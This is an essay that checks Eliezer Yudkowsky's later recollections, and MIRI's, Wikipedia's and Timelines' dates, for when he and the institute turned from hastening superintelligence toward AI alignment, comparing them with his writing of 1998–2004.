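Most of the later accounts rely at least partly on Yudkowsky's memory, so their agreement adds little evidence for the dates they give. In a cached copy of its history page, MIRI dates his realisation to 2000–2003 and links the word "realized" to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a post he wrote in September 2008. In a January 2024 update on its mission and strategy, MIRI put the shift to alignment "around 2003" and linked to the same post. The Timelines entry for 2000–2003 uses the phrase "naturalistic awakening", the title of another post in the series. Wikipedia cites MIRI's 2024 update. Yudkowsky was writing in public throughout the period, so his memory can be checked against what he wrote then.

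### What Yudkowsky remembered in 2008

Yudkowsky wrote the posts for the blog Overcoming Bias as lessons in how a clever person can go wrong, and he named his earlier selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001". GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative site for reading the LessWrong forum, dates two of the main posts to 25 and 30 September. Both are part of the same retelling, written within a week, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

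In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalled that his parents told him experience mattered more than intelligence, and that he decided anyone who played down intelligence didn't understand it. He came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as another attempt to play down intelligence. He concluded that greater intelligence would necessarily bring greater morality.

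By 1997 he had an argument for this, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose there is a probability p that some outcomes really are better than others. If none are, every action has the same value, so that case doesn't affect the comparison. The advantage of building a superintelligence is then p × (B − N), where B and N are the values of building it and not building it if some outcomes are better. For any p above zero, this is positive if B is larger than N. He thought B was larger, because humans had failed to work out what matters and a superintelligence could do it for them. He didn't see the possibility that the AI would kill everyone as an objection, because either killing everyone was right, or nothing was right and building the AI was no worse than anything else.

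In 2008 he saw that the argument had a hidden assumption, that any mind able to work out what was right would feel bound to do it.

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky first allowed in 2000 for the possibility that superintelligences would not derive their motives from pure logic. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project and back one that respected their wish. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism shouldn't have cause to regret it, and he tried to live as though his thoughts might be broadcast to the whole world. He therefore began to work out a fallback morality. He remembered this as patching a small hole in a theory he otherwise thought perfect. If he remembered correctly,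 the institute did not first adopt safe design as an aim out of fear of AI.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky described the next two years as a series of small retreats. With a fallback in place, he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, without rethinking the plan. In 2001 he still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. (The book edition changed the institute's name in that sentence to "MIRI".) Even in 2002 he had not ruled out that his 1997 plan could have worked.

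He traced the end of this retreat to an abstract idea that came to him while he was writing a science-fiction story. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he explained that he had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, which produces complicated designs without foresight. For the story, he needed a third thing, a physical effect that forced certain outcomes with no mind behind it. He asked what the three had in common and called the answer an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such a process can steer towards any outcome, depending on the goal someone gives it, and its power does not make that goal good.

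He then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and saw that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as the design was coherent enough to predict, the AI would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky dated this look back at his earlier thinking to "late 2002". He wrote that he knew he had to stop and admit he didn't yet know how to build an AI. He hadn't done so in 2001 mainly because AI researchers lose status by admitting this, and because he hadn't believed "on a gut level" that the Singularity could fail. He had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and he now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk.

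### His memory and his writing of the time

| Period | What he remembered | What he wrote then | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the founding | A superintelligence would do what is right | 1998: it would follow any objective morality. March 2000: its motives are a coin flip | Partial |
| Autumn 2000 | Friendly AI was a fallback in case nothing is objectively right | September 2000: an AI needs default goals in case life has no objective meaning | Close |
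| 2001 | He made AI safer on paper but kept the plan and the hurry | June 2001: build a Friendly AI soon after it becomes feasible | Close |
| 2001 | He thought scientific secrecy was wrong | September 2000: he defended a closed private team | Poor |
| Late 2002 | He knew he had to stop | May 2003: a working theory is "very hard". May 2004: building must wait | Possible |

Yudkowsky already held the early belief in December 1998, when he argued in an exchange with Nick Bostrom that if something really is the moral thing to do, minds created after the Singularity would be bound by the same reasoning (Yudkowsky, 1998). He added that if such minds weren't bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem". Bostrom replied that he wasn't at all certain, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. Yudkowsky could already see what would follow if he was wrong, so his later statement that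 he had assumed AI was free of any "hint of danger" is too strong.

The 1997 argument reconciles his March 2000 remark that AIs might "wipe us out" with the 2008 account, which the remark seems to contradict. On that argument, human extinction would either be the right outcome or not matter, so he could think it quite possible without seeing it as a reason to stop. A mention of catastrophe in his writing from before the autumn of 2000 is therefore weak evidence that he already saw AI as a threat in the sense he later did.

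Yudkowsky's memory seems to be wrong on two points. He recalled that in 2001 he had not yet admitted any important mistake, but on 6 November 2000 he told the Extropians list that he had been cavalier about Friendly AI and had given up the assumption behind it. A reader who commented on *My Naturalistic Awakening* when it first appeared thought that most of the change had come about a year earlier than Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky also remembered thinking in 2001 that only villains kept research secret, but in September 2000 he had defended keeping the institute's technology secret.

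Yudkowsky had warned readers that his dates might be wrong. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he wrote that he couldn't stand to reread his old work, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he wasn't sure what order events happened in, "let alone what year".

His recollection also understates how worried he was in 2001. He recalled recommending Friendly AI "just to be sure", when he didn't know whether a superintelligence could have a pointless goal. That fits the cautious way he told the story of the AI and the Riemann Hypothesis in *Creating Friendly AI*. But in the same work he called an unfriendly AI a total loss for humanity.

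Late 2002 is the most important date and the hardest to test. No known text from those months announces a halt. In his fundraising appeal of November 2002, Yudkowsky wanted to develop as much theory as possible in advance, which he could have written before or after the change. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* found another text, dated 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. He offered his ideas to anyone who could supply at least $100 million a year to begin, but wrote that humanity was paying too little attention for that, while "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The reader couldn't tell whether he had written this before or after his realisation. The text doesn't show him giving up on AI, since it explains why the institute had chosen AI.

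Sources disagree on the year. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003, but Yudkowsky gave late 2002 in one post. The difference may come from his own arithmetic. In that post he also spoke of six years, which would run from 1996. In the other he wondered how he had missed the flaw in his 1997 design for six years, which would give 2003.

The best support for his account is a message he sent to SL4 on 29 December 2004, almost four years before the posts. In a reply to Justin Corwin, a list member who had tried to estimate what AI might be worth to investors, Yudkowsky mentioned in passing that he had once been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He blamed this partly on his parents and other people who had kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality, and he gave the same explanation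 in 2008.

He also wrote that he yearned for the days when he thought he could "throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He now believed a Friendly AI had to come from a complete theory and use only algorithms whose workings its designers understood. He had also learned "the hard way" that a project has to be adequate, and that being the best project counts for nothing. In 2008 he expressed the same lesson by saying that he was not "graded on a curve". He had therefore drawn the main conclusions of the 2008 posts by the end of 2004. The message doesn't establish when he drew them, but it limits how much he could have made up later.

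### MIRI's dates, 2000 to 2003

MIRI's entry for these years combines the realisation that there was an alignment problem with the decision to spend most research effort on it. The realisation fits Safe design, which appeared in Yudkowsky's posts by September 2000, and the decision is close to Condition. If he resolved in late 2002 to finish the theory before building, MIRI's date range covers both events, though the institute didn't publish the condition until May 2004.

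The range doesn't date Mission. In September 2008, Yudkowsky still meant to build a general AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the post MIRI links to, he defended a position that he thought nobody else held: he intended to build a general AI, admitted that he couldn't yet do so, and was working on what he didn't know. In a comment, the AI researcher Shane Legg summed up the plan as solving Friendliness first and only then building a powerful AI. Legg thought this was risky because anyone who worked in that order would probably finish after somebody else had built the first powerful AI. Another reader answered that finishing sooner was pointless unless the plan led to a good outcome. All three took for granted that the plan ended with an AI.

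MIRI's account of the institute's starting point is also too simple. In the 2024 update, MIRI said the founding goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. MIRI is right about the haste. The assumption fairly describes what Yudkowsky believed in the late 1990s, but he was abandoning it around the time he founded the institute and no longer held it by 23 September 2000, two months after the founding.

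MIRI must have written the current version of its history page in or after September 2025, because its last item is the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Anyone writing a history that leads up to that book has a reason to make the discovery of the alignment problem the first major event, and little reason to mention that the institute kept planning to build an AI for years afterwards.

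### Wikipedia's date, 2005

The Wikipedia article covers the move to Silicon Valley and the new focus on risk in one sentence, which begins "In 2005" and cites two sources. One, MIRI's 2024 update, puts the shift around 2003. The other, the New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), appeared ten years after the move and is at best a second-hand record of how the institute described itself in 2005.

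The year is right for the move, which took place on 2 February, but too late for any of the warnings. The institute had already called unfriendly AI a potential catastrophe in 2001 and made safety a condition for its own project in 2004. In his message to Corwin, five weeks before the move, Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers wouldn't consider that humanity might be "in imminent danger of extinction". He described his purpose as preventing an AI from turning the solar system into paperclips, and said he knew of no consideration that should override it.

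That last remark comes close to the Mission sign, closer than anything the institute published before 2010. A generous reader could accept it as a statement of Yudkowsky's personal mission. But he thought preventing the disaster required somebody to build a Friendly AI first, and he made the remark while arguing with one man on a mailing list. In November 2005, the institute's supporters were still describing its goal as building an AI.

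The year 2005 does fall within the bracket for Speed, which runs from May 2004 to April 2006. That is probably a coincidence, as the Wikipedia sentence isn't about haste. Its writer may have combined two facts, only one of which had a date, and applied that date to both.

### Timelines' long evolution, 2000 to 2012

A second wiki chronology, Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, describes the institute's mission as evolving from "creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI" between 2000 and 2012. It is the only one of the three accounts that clearly dates Mission, and the only one that describes a gradual change. The purpose stated on the institute's tax returns changed in much the same way.

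The end dates belong to a period in the history of AI safety as a whole, which the contributors close just before the institute took its new name, so they don't show that the mission was still changing in 2012. The first clear statement of the new mission is from 2010. The chronology takes its starting point from the tax return for 2000, so it begins with an aim of *Friendly* AI, whereas MIRI's account begins with acceleration. The founders' posts of September 2000 are consistent with both.

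Recent journalism is less useful for dating the change. New Statesman (2025) reports that the institute was founded to create "a transhuman artificial intelligence", which agrees with the early posts. But in the magazine's account, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, then wrote *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and then found the collaborators with whom he set up the institute. In fact, he wrote the first version of that document in 1998 and started LessWrong in 2009.

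A machine-written chronology in an online discussion of MIRI's strategy also dates the institute's change of course to around 2003. It takes that date from MIRI's 2024 update and the founding purpose from Timelines, so it isn't independent evidence. One person in the discussion recalled having believed that there was originally a plan, around "2004 +/- 3 years", to build an extremely powerful AI, but didn't know when Yudkowsky and others had changed their minds. This is a vague memory from someone who came to the field later, but it fits the evidence that the intention to build an AI continued after 2003.

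### Late wording or a tidied memory

If Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002, the institute took between about sixteen and twenty months to publish the condition that followed from it, and more than three years to disown its advice to hurry. One explanation is that the institute's public wording lagged behind his beliefs. The loss of status he described gives one motive for delay. New ideas also reached the mailing lists first, then the bulletin, and much later the website and the tax return, which fits this explanation. Emerson admitted in 2006 that parts of the site were out of date, which is direct evidence of the lag.

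Delay explains the old web pages better than it explains Yudkowsky's own posts. He had suggested toning down the message for newcomers, but SL4 was a list for people who already knew the subject, and he wrote there with little restraint. In his replies to Hibbard in May 2003, he didn't mention a decision to stop work on building an AI, as he might have been expected to do if he had made it five months earlier and as abruptly as he later remembered. Perhaps he had changed his mind about the difficulty by then and worked out the policy over the following year.

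This favours the other explanation, that Yudkowsky came to remember a slow change as a single reversal. The moral of the 2008 posts was that a person who finds a basic assumption false should stop at once and rethink everything, and a story with that moral needs a moment when the person stops. The two errors about 2000 and 2001 also make the younger Yudkowsky seem slower to learn than he was, which makes the final break look larger.

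Still, he described the change as partly gradual. He wrote that in 2001 there was no "single watershed moment", only "little opinion shifts", and that the collapse came after two years of these. MIRI's history page has one sentence about the realisation and a link to the last post, so its readers learn about the collapse but not the two years of shifts before it. Other people therefore did much of the tidying when they shortened his account.

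A delay in updating the texts best explains why the institute's statements about speed and mission changed late, because the old sentences stayed in use after people there had stopped defending them. Compressed memory better explains why later accounts give a single date for the arrival of safe design, danger and the safety condition, which appeared in the texts over nearly four years.

Neither explanation allows for disagreement inside the institute, though its 2008 grant to OpenCog may be a sign of some. Yudkowsky's change of mind, whenever it came, did not determine what everyone else there would do. The SL4 archive from October 2002 to May 2003 is the most promising place to look for a firmer date, since he posted there often and every message has a time stamp.
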